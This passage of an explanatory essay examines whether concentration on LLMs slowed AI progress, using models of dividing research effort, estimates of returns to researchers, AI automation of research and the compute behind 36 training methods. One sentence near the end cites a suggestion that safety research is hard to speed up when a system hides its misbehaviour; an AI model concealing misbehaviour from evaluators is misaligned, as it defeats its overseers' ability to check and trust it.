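Chollet's test for his claim was ARC, his collection of puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small grids filled with symbols. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. Chollet says ordinary people score about 85%. When Patel asked whether an LLM would reach 80% within a year, Chollet was "pretty skeptical".

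In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to something truly new. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the test Chollet had chosen, in a configuration that used 172 times as much compute as its standard one. One test is hardly a critical mass, but Chollet, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), called the jump "surprising and important" and credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. He noted that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

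LLM-based systems have since gone much further. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves. Mathematicians had failed to solve it since 1991, so the models had no stored solution to retrieve. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that its best public model completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. The best system had managed 2.5% when researchers introduced the test a year earlier. The model still failed on most of the projects, so it is some way from AGI.

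These results make "off-ramp" a poor description of LLMs. An approach that leads away from AGI should not produce new mathematics, and even if LLMs need a further component, they now look more like part of the way to AGI than a detour. Chollet can fairly answer that scaling alone barely raised the ARC score, and that the jump came with a new method, training models to reason step by step. He had argued beforehand that models needed to search for a solution while working on a problem. But the researchers who developed that method were working on LLMs, at the company he had blamed for delaying AGI.

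His estimate of the delay compares the actual world with one nobody has observed, in which the same people and machines were spread across more approaches. The success of LLMs reveals little about how far the neglected approaches would have gone with similar support. Transformer says it is increasingly likely that LLMs will reach some threshold of general intelligence before any alternative can pull ahead. That could happen because LLMs are the better approach, or because they had most of the resources.

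### What draws researchers to the leading approach

The usual terms for this problem come from James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining and using what an organisation already knows, and exploration means experimenting with what it doesn't. March's central point is that the benefits of exploration are less certain and arrive later, often in another part of the organisation. A group that learns from feedback therefore keeps shifting effort to exploitation, which helps at first but can eventually ruin the group. The reason Sutskever gives for companies liking scaling is a clear example of this.

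March also built a model of how agreement spreads. Members of an organisation hold right and wrong beliefs about a list of facts. In each round, they adopt some of the organisation's official beliefs, and the organisation revises those to match the beliefs of members who are right more often. When members learn fast, everyone soon agrees, but the organisation ends up with fewer correct beliefs. When they learn slowly, they keep beliefs that differ from the official ones for longer, and some of these are right and become official before the members drop them.

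Pay is one reason AI researchers concentrate on the leading approach. LeCun said in a 2026 talk, covered in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that laboratories poach the same engineers from one another and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating. High salaries for LLM work also make other research more expensive. A researcher who could earn several times as much at a large laboratory gives up the difference every year she stays with an unfashionable idea, and a small group that wants to hire her has to match the offer or find someone willing to work for less.

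Chips have a similar effect because manufacturers design them for the calculations that today's models need. A method with a different pattern of calculation therefore starts at a disadvantage, regardless of its merits.

Chollet told Patel that a benchmark becomes popular when existing methods can already make some headway on it. One group gets a good result, others write papers to beat it, and a problem that resists all current methods attracts nobody. Patel found that experienced machine learning researchers had never heard of ARC, Chollet's benchmark. Chollet also said that the big laboratories had tried ARC, done badly and published nothing, so outsiders had no record of where the leading approach was weak. Peer review can add to the effect. A new method usually performs worse at first than one that thousands of people have tuned for years, so a reviewer who expects a record score will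 reject it when it most needs more work.

*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole field's attention can narrow to one approach. The people who make an approach dominant talk about what it can do, and its limits become visible only later. Other researchers are busy using the new abilities it gives them, and a successor is often obvious only in retrospect. The paper lists six possible successors, including computer hardware that imitates nerve tissue and "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic.

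Career incentives also discourage researchers from looking for other approaches. LeCun posted rules for running a research laboratory, which the blog post *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) reproduces. He warned that incremental work is easier and less risky than ambitious work, told managers not to judge people by short-term impact or numbers of papers, and advised them to hide promising rogue projects from senior executives. By his account, Mark Zuckerberg supported work on alternatives at LeCun's own laboratory at Meta, but a reorganisation in 2025 made the laboratory serve the short-term goals of Meta's LLM teams. Jensen and colleagues mention another obstacle, which is that brain-like hardware draws on neuroscience, physics and several other fields, and a young researcher may not want to spend years learning them all.

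Of the ways concentration crowds out other approaches, Chollet stressed closed publication most. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC prize, pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no technical detail, although open sharing had produced the transformer. A laboratory that publishes nothing bets that it will find the breakthrough alone. Critics of concentration can also be secretive. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about why people learn so much better than machines, but declined to give them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

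It is less clear that secrecy makes research more uniform. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) simulates scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, judging by her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If the better method does badly at first by chance, everyone who hears about it may drop it, and once nobody uses it, nobody can discover the mistake. Scientists who all hear every result agree quickly, but they are wrong more often than scientists who each hear from only a few others, because some of the latter keep testing the unpopular method long enough to find that it is better.

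Zollman's real-world example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. On Zollman's account, secrecy could therefore protect minority ideas from a premature consensus. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, the scientists are few and each collects little evidence. AI research has a great many scientists, and its secrecy is only partial. Everyone can see that LLMs sell, but the details of failed experiments stay private, so the consensus spreads without the evidence against it.

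### Dividing teams between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher examines how a field should divide its researchers among competing approaches. He starts from the chemists of the late eighteenth century, nearly all of whom abandoned one theory of burning for another within thirty years. If every chemist had always worked on the theory that looked most probable, nobody would have developed the rival while it looked weak. A field therefore does better when some of its members work on an approach they consider less likely to be right.

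An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Approach A has a 0.6 chance of being viable, meaning that it can produce the breakthrough at all, and approach B has an independent 0.3 chance. Each team working on a viable approach has a 0.2 chance of success.

With *a* teams on A, all of them fail with chance 0.8^*a* even if A is viable. The same holds for *b* teams on B. So

chance of success through A = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^*a*)

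chance of success through B = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^*b*)

and the chance that at least one team succeeds is one minus the chance that both approaches fail. With ten teams on A, this is 0.6 × (1 − 0.107), or 53.6%. With eight on A and two on B, the chances are 49.9% and 10.8%, which combine to 1 − 0.501 × 0.892, or 55.3%.

| Total teams | On A | On B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
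| 10 | 10 | 0 | 53.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 55.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 52.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 70.7% |
| 100 | 53 | 47 | 72.0% |

A larger field gains more from spreading its people across approaches. With ten teams, the best split beats putting everyone on A by less than two percentage points, and an even split is worse than no split. Adding ninety more teams to A raises the chance of success only from 53.6% to 60%, and more teams can't raise it further because A has only a 60% chance of working at all. Moving ten of the hundred teams to B adds almost eleven points, and the ninety left on A are about as likely as a hundred to find whatever it has to offer.

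Crowding out is the strongest objection to the previous section's argument from growth. In Davidson's model, faster research growth means more trials, but a hundredth attempt at an approach that cannot work adds little to the chance of a breakthrough.

The example doesn't support Chollet's claim that a smaller, more varied field made faster progress. A hundred teams all working on A have a 60% chance of success, which is still higher than ten teams would have with the best possible split. The smaller field does better only if the larger one chooses badly. If A had a 20% chance of being viable and B a 50% chance, ten teams divided evenly would succeed 42.5% of the time, and a hundred teams on A only 20%. Chollet's claim therefore depends on LLMs having been a poor choice, and their record since 2024 makes that harder to believe.

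### What teams choose for themselves

*New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes how scientists divide themselves among approaches without any plan, by responding to grants, prizes and prestige as well as to evidence. Kitcher showed that wanting personal credit can help spread them out. A scientist who cares only about working on the theory most likely to be true joins the majority, while one who wants the prize may prefer an unlikely approach with few rivals.

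If the first team to succeed on each approach wins a prize, and all teams on that approach are equally likely to be first, then with all ten teams on A, each has a 53.6%/10, or 5.4%, chance of a prize. A team that moves to B alone has a 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, chance, so one team moves. The nine left on A now have a 5.8% chance each. If a second team moved, the two on B would each have a 10.8%/2, or 5.4%, chance, so the second team stays on A. Teams that maximize their own chances therefore split nine and one, although eight and two would be better for the field.

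The gap arises because each team considers its own chance of winning the prize, much of which comes at the other teams' expense. The tenth team on A has a 5.4% chance of the prize but raises the chance that anyone succeeds by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if it worked on B. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that this crowding leads competing firms to put too many resources into the most rewarding problems and to tackle them too soon. In the paper's model, all the research combined is worth no more than if every firm had worked on the least valuable problem that any firm finds worth pursuing.

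In the example, though, the waste shrinks as the field grows. Under the same prize rule, 67 of a hundred teams would choose A and 33 would choose B, with a 72% chance of success, about the best that any division can give. If there were a single prize for both approaches, awarded at random to one of the successful teams, ten teams would all choose A, but a hundred would still divide 78 to 22. So competition for a prize cannot by itself explain why a large field would leave B nearly empty. March found something similar in a second model, where only first place counts. As the number of contestants rises, a contestant gains more from unusual results, good or bad, than from a better average. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute will almost certainly lose if it copies them, but it might win if it tries something else.

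Other economists have found stronger reasons for firms to crowd into the same approach. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Daron Acemoglu (2011) considers a technology that nobody wants yet but that will one day be valuable. A firm that improves it now earns nothing until demand arrives, and by then someone else will probably have built on the firm's work to make a better version. If rivals have a 20% chance each year of superseding an invention and demand is ten years away, the inventor has an 11% chance of still owning the best version when demand arrives. Firms therefore neglect such technologies even when society would gain from early work on them. Acemoglu's partial remedy is variety among researchers, because some will work on alternatives out of interest or conviction, as LeCun has for decades.

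Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017), in *The Direction of Innovation*, identify two distortions. Firms race towards projects they can finish quickly, and they avoid projects whose later benefits will go to rivals. Both discourage work on a new approach to AI, since it takes longer than improving an LLM and competitors can copy the basic idea once it works. Bryan and Lemus also show that these distortions are hard to correct with patents or prizes, because the right reward for an invention depends on how good the projects were that everybody passed over, which a government doesn't know.

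Both economic models describe profit-seeking firms. Universities and public funders can ignore some of the pressures on such firms, and Jensen and colleagues credit US federal money with supporting alternative approaches to AI long before anyone could tell which would succeed. The models also don't estimate the size of the effect in AI. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* includes an essay on companies' role in narrowing AI research, but only measurement can show whether the research has in fact narrowed.

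### When concentration does little harm

The argument for spreading out depends on doubt about whether A is viable. If A were certain to be viable, ten teams on A would succeed 89.3% of the time, and moving two of them to B would lower that to 85%. Even without certainty, keeping all ten teams on A is best once its chance of being viable passes about 76%. With a hundred teams, at least one should work on B unless A is practically certain to be viable. Evidence that LLMs are a viable approach therefore weakens the case for alternatives much more slowly in a large field than in a small one.

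Concentration also does less harm if B needs tools that A produces. Suppose each team on B has only a 2% chance of success until A has supplied those tools. Putting eight teams on A and two on B then gives 50.5%, three points less than putting all ten on A. Several real alternatives would draw on LLM work in this way. The method Chollet recommended to Patel lies between LLMs and traditional program search, with a learned store of building blocks and a deep search for ways to combine them. The makers of LLMs have built the largest such stores. Transformer describes start-ups that join LLMs to symbolic reasoning. LeCun wants a different kind of model, but he would still train neural networks on the chips that the LLM boom has paid for. The argument for concentrating first is much weaker for alternatives that use little of this, such as brain-like hardware.

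B's share of teams can also fall while the search speeds up. If a field grows from ten teams to a hundred and the number on B rises from two to three, B's share falls from 20% to 3%, but the chance of success through B rises from 10.8% to 14.6%, and the overall chance from 55.3% to 65.9%. B is crowded out only in relative terms, since it has more teams than before but far fewer than the larger field could have given it. For progress to be "set back," in Chollet's words, the number of teams on B would have to fall, or each team would have to become less productive because its people are less able or its experiments have become too expensive.

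Finally, each team in the example chooses only once. If all hundred teams could try A, see it fail and move to B, they would reach the same 72% as the best division, only later. Concentration would then delay the field, as Chollet says it has. The length of the delay would depend on how soon researchers could recognise that A had failed, and it could be years if A kept improving without succeeding.

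## How much each added researcher contributes

In the example with a hundred teams, the ninety extra teams on approach A added little because they mostly repeated one another's successes or failures. Economists meet the same problem when they ask how much faster an industry improves as it hires researchers. Their standard equation comes from Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from Epoch AI, write it in this form:

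growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, for example how many times less computation a program needs for a fixed job than it once did.
- *I* is the research effort at a given time, usually a number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets the units.
- λ measures the duplication effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them find the same things at the same time. If it is 0, their number makes no difference.
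- β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, each 1% improvement takes as much effort as the last. If it is positive, each takes more.

Davidson's model of research is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 1 − φ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of AI research getting harder. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data, so they can't get those gains again.

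Suppose a hundred researchers make progress about 30 times as fast as one. If speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, then 100^λ = 30, so λ = ln 30 / ln 100, or about 0.74. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed by 2^0.74, or about 1.67. On average, each of the hundred contributes 30% of what a lone researcher would, but the hundredth adds only about 22%, because the other ninety-nine would have found some of what she finds anyway.

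The 67% gain in the growth rate doesn't last. As the technology improves, *A*^(−β) shrinks, and if β is 1, growth falls back to its old rate once the technology is 67% better than when the new staff arrived. Growth stays steady only if *I*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, and the technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the research effort. Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is one half, a field that adds 10% to its staff every year improves its technology by about 5% a year.

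Many studies measure only *r*, which combines the effects of duplicated work and rising difficulty. Predicting what would happen next year if a laboratory doubled its staff requires λ itself.

### Falling research productivity in the United States

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and calculates this for computer chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises the results. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, came to require 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. For the whole economy, research productivity has halved every 13 years.

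The figure for the economy compares two series and depends on the accuracy of both. The first is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the growth of labour and capital does not explain. The second is an indirect count of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues obtained by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and the researcher count grew 5.15%. At that rate the count doubles roughly every 14 years, so if economic growth is steady, growth per researcher halves about as often.

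Critics doubt both the measures of innovation and the counts of researchers. Shkliarevsky reports the objections of Alexey Guzey, who argues that total factor productivity is not a reliable measure of innovation and that a few chosen industries can't represent research in general. Guzey says nobody really knows whether research productivity is falling. Counting researchers is no easier. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, the number of specialists starts near zero and grows much faster than the number of people whose work contributes. Counting only specialists therefore makes productivity appear to fall faster than counting all contributors would. AI has the same problem,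 since conference submissions have grown several times as fast as the total number of AI papers.

Even perfectly measured series might not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and found a β of about 3.1 for the whole economy. With λ at 0.74, the same returns would imply a β of about 2.3. It is hard to tell from the data which pair of values is right, because both series rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ from β.

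They also fitted the equation to the same data without fixing λ in advance. Their best estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so almost any plausible value fits. Even zero is possible, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth. If there were no effect, chance would still produce a link this strong about 13% of the time.

That is weak evidence for an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. Total factor productivity depends on much besides domestic research. It fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983, although the stock of known ideas presumably did not shrink. Economy-wide data are too coarse to measure duplication, and they are a poor guide to what an AI laboratory gains by hiring.

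### Lower average ability in a growing field

Researchers also differ in ability. If the most able people enter a field first, later recruits add less, which can look like duplicated work or harder problems even when there is neither. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure this for the United States, where the number of researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 and their share of the workforce rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

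Ekerdt and Wu had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from pay. In surveys of US graduates, researchers who left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to choosing other work are less able than the average researcher. Pay among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to university, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. Ekerdt and Wu built a model in which people choose whether to go to university and then whether to do research, and fitted it to these patterns. In the model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49%, mainly because higher education had expanded.

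If the number of researchers grows sixfold but their average ability halves, effective effort only about triples. An estimate based on headcount alone would show the same shortfall as a λ of about 0.62, even if no researchers duplicated each other's work.

Ekerdt and Wu nevertheless treat the fall in average ability separately from duplication, because the two differ in the long run. Duplication gets worse as the number of researchers rises, but average ability falls only while researchers' share of the workforce is rising. Correcting for this fall makes the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models 1.85 times as high. In the equation, falling average ability accounts for nearly half of the apparent rise in difficulty.

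Inferring ability from pay requires strong assumptions, including that the spread of talent in the population did not change over 57 years. The 2026 appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, forthcoming in the American Economic Review, adds more direct evidence. Surveys have followed one group of young Americans since 1979 and another since 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more widely spread test scores in the later group, while other workers' scores did not change this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustments for year and type of technology. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this may partly reflect differences in experience. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so equally able people would produce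 less early in their careers.

It is unclear whether the same thing is happening in AI. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce and pays very well, so it can draw the ablest people out of other fields. That would keep up the average ability of AI researchers and lower the average in the fields they left. But a laboratory that doubles its staff every year may have to lower its hiring standards anyway.

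### Estimates for software

Software is closer to AI, and Erdil and colleagues found their best data in computer chess. Developers frequently update Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used its gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 to work out how much less computation each version needed to play as well as an earlier one. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which contributors try out proposed changes.

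These two series move together less closely than the economic ones, which made it possible to estimate the exponents separately. The estimates were 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for *r*. With λ at 0.39, doubling the effort speeds progress by 31%, less than half the gain in the example with λ at 0.74. This time the link between effort and progress was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004). The low λ implies strong duplication, which agrees with Sequeira and Neves's (2020) review of many earlier estimates, cited by Erdil and colleagues. The review found fairly steep diminishing returns to added research effort.

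But the number of tests doesn't measure how many people contributed or how many different ideas they tried. One contributor with a hundred ideas and another with a hundred versions of one idea generate the same number of tests. Contributors may also try harder when progress is fast, so part of the link may come from progress increasing effort. An estimate for AI would have the same problem, because investors also tend to put in more money when progress is fast.

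For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for how fast efficiency had improved, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. SAT solvers, in the third row of the table, are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes.

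| Kind of software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Returns *r* (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

An *r* of 1 means that each doubling of research effort goes with a doubling of efficiency. Three of the four ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates of λ are even less precise. Its range in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6, so these data provide almost no information about duplication.

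Tadepalli made a similar estimate for today's AI laboratories. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, while the computation that models need for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the second rate by the first, on a logarithmic scale, gives an *r* of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.5. When Erdil and colleagues used the same shortcut on Stockfish, they got 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate. The shortcut is most reliable when effort and technology have both grown steadily for a long time, but AI laboratories have grown this fast only since late 2022. The compute available for their experiments also grew over those years and may explain part of the efficiency gain.

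### People and machines in one equation

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to divide the credit between researchers and computers. They describe research output as

output = productivity × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

where *K* is the stock of computing power and *L* the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers alone raises output by 74%, and doubling the compute alone raises it by 15%. Doubling both doubles output.

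The exponents come from pay data, not data on AI. In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring until the last researcher adds as much as she costs. If labour has an exponent of 0.8, the last researcher adds 0.8 × output/*L*, so the wages of all *L* researchers come to 80% of output. Labour's exponent therefore equals its share of output. In the US industry that provides scientific research and development services, pay makes up about 80% of value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), so Douglas and Verstyuk gave labour an exponent of 0.8 and assigned the remaining 0.2 to compute. Figures for the whole US economy would have left about 0.45 for compute.

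They then compared the equation with six measures of AI output, adjusting only the starting level of each. The share of variation it accounted for ranged from 66% for image recognition to 93% for patents. The equation could also explain why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. With an exponent of 0.2, output grows at a fifth of the rate of compute.

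A close fit is weak evidence, because almost any two series that rise steadily for decades will match well. The factor of five also leaves out any contribution from added researchers. If compute alone accounts for a doubling every ten years, growth in staff should have made output rise faster, unless each researcher became less productive. Papers and patents do lie mostly above the prediction in the early decades and below it in the last one.

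The inputs are also rough. *L* is a broad count of US computing jobs, and *K* covers all US computers, on the assumption that AI research uses a constant share of them. Douglas and Verstyuk give a reason to doubt this assumption, noting that Nvidia's revenue equalled 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022.

The payroll figure is even harder to transfer to today's AI. It comes from an industry that does research of every kind, most of it far less dependent on computers than AI research is. At a laboratory that spends more on computing than on people, the same reasoning would give compute the larger exponent. The two exponents also add up to 1 by assumption, so the equation has no duplication effect as long as compute grows in step with staff, and the 0.8 is therefore not evidence that λ is high.

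AI researchers rate their own effort below cheaper computing as a source of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They still considered all five inputs important, and their ratings of the five were close enough that Grace and colleagues count them as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives most progress.

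The survey's wording may explain part of the ranking. For computing, respondents had to imagine that costs had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. If computing had actually become 100 times cheaper, they would imagine it had become 10 times cheaper, so a given budget would buy a tenth as much computation as it actually does. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, cutting compute to a tenth reduces output by 37%, while halving it reduces output by 13%. The inputs also overlap, since researchers produce the progress in algorithms.

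Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misread the question, because far more than expected answered 0% or 100%. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for researcher effort means that half as much effort would have achieved nothing in ten years. The survey is better evidence that researchers disagree about what drives AI progress than it is for any particular ranking of those factors.

### AI systems as added researchers

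Laboratories can now use AI to add research effort without hiring anyone. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the total that humans do. Once AI systems do about as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

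In Jones's equation, adding AI systems makes *I* larger, as though they and people were interchangeable. Tadepalli shows why that is implausible. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre model could replace an excellent one. Copies might also repeat one another's work more than people do, since they have the same training and probably tend towards the same ideas.

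Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another, only some of which AI can do. People still have to do the rest, so their time limits the research as a whole, however much computing power goes to the automated tasks.

The share of AI research that AI systems already do is hard to measure. Tadepalli describes an attempt by Favaro and Wright (2026), who sorted Anthropic's model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Tadepalli therefore estimates the pace of automation from the length of the tasks that AI can handle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and finds the length at which the best models succeed half the time. That length has doubled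 every four to seven months. If research work is divided between short and long tasks in the same proportions as METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. But METR chose its tasks to test models, so they may not reflect how researchers spend their time.

Suppose AI took over a quarter of the work completely and people moved to the other three quarters. Each remaining task would then get 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as much human effort. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, total effort can rise by at most 33%, which speeds up progress by 24% when λ is 0.74. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, extra work on automated tasks partly makes up for too little work on the others, so total effort can rise to at most about 2.1 times its original level, which speeds up progress by 73%. The true gain should be smaller in either case,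 since supervision takes staff time and chips are limited.

For breakthroughs, the kind of research work AI does may matter more than how much of it AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of AI research as generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It notes that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely neglect generating and choosing ideas.

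In an experiment cited by Chan and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) had AI systems predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and the systems sometimes outperformed human experts. Those predictions could be checked against benchmark scores, but AI may help less where results are harder to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that safety research may be harder to speed up than work on capabilities, because it is hard to tell whether safety has improved when a system hides its misbehaviour.

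How much an added researcher contributes also depends on how slow or expensive it is to test ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI research belongs partly to each group. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but a new training method may need a large run before anyone knows whether it works.

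AI systems may therefore help with exploration mainly where a quick measurement can show which option is better. Such a measurement is seldom possible for an unfamiliar approach, and a system that ranks ideas by expected score would pass over it, as a peer reviewer might. But cheap AI labour lets someone with an unpopular idea build and test it without first persuading colleagues to help. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

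### One jump in the chess data

These estimates of returns all concern steady progress, such as small yearly gains in a productivity index or a program's efficiency. The power for breakthroughs could be lower if most new researchers join the leading approach, or close to 1 if each tries something different. With a power of 0.4, a field that grew a hundredfold would make breakthroughs about 6 times as often, and with 0.8, about 40 times as often. The history of AI doesn't show which figure is closer, because people disagree on whether it contains two breakthroughs or six.

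The Stockfish data include one event that resembles a breakthrough. In 2020 the developers gave the program a small neural network for judging positions, and its efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to add random jumps to their equation to accommodate this. When they tested whether the fitted equation could predict later years, they kept 2020 in the data used for fitting, because without it such a jump would have been almost impossible under the equation. Even with 2020 included, jumps of that size were uncommon in their simulated histories. The number of tests helped to account for progress in ordinary years, but the largest advance had to be modeled as a random jump.

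## How much compute a new idea needs

Thinking of a new method takes hardly any compute beyond any earlier experiments that suggested it. Testing the idea takes more, and showing that it works at full scale takes far more. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, which persuaded much of the field that transformers were worth scaling, took about 7,500 times as much, and Grok 4 took more than 12 million times as much.

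More compute could do a lot to bring a breakthrough closer if researchers have promising ideas but too little compute to find out which ones work at scale, provided that some of the added compute goes to those ideas. More compute does little good if researchers lack ideas.

### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025) estimated the transformer's figure in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogues 36 methods, to find out whether legal limits on compute would slow the invention of better ones. He chose methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described their training in detail. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

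For each method, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for all the models the researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips, where the paper gave it. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Year | What it does | Compute (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
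| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Lets every word draw directly on the others | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides a model's working data among many chips | Almost none | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Reorders the transformer's calculations so that less data has to move | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Sets the best balance of model size and data | 1 × 10^23 | Not known |
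| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses only part of the network for each word | 1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 4 × 10^23 | Not known |

Nine of the methods, a quarter of the total, needed almost no computation. Eight of these nine carry out an existing calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could check them by running a few steps. Some still needed a lot of hardware, because a way of dividing work among hundreds of chips has to be tested on hundreds of chips.

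Among the other 27, the compute behind new methods grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range from 1.86 to 3.38. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the compute behind a typical new method shrank by 40–50% a year relative to those runs.

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have fitted within the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. The transformer fits easily within both limits. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight P100s, older Nvidia chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Eight H100s running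 at 40% of their maximum speed could repeat every experiment in their paper in about three and a half hours.

But "about half" is an average over ten years, and the recent methods used much more compute than the early ones. All eight methods from 2024 in the catalogue used more compute than GPT-2, and seven used more than thirty times as much. If the trend continues, the typical method in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s.

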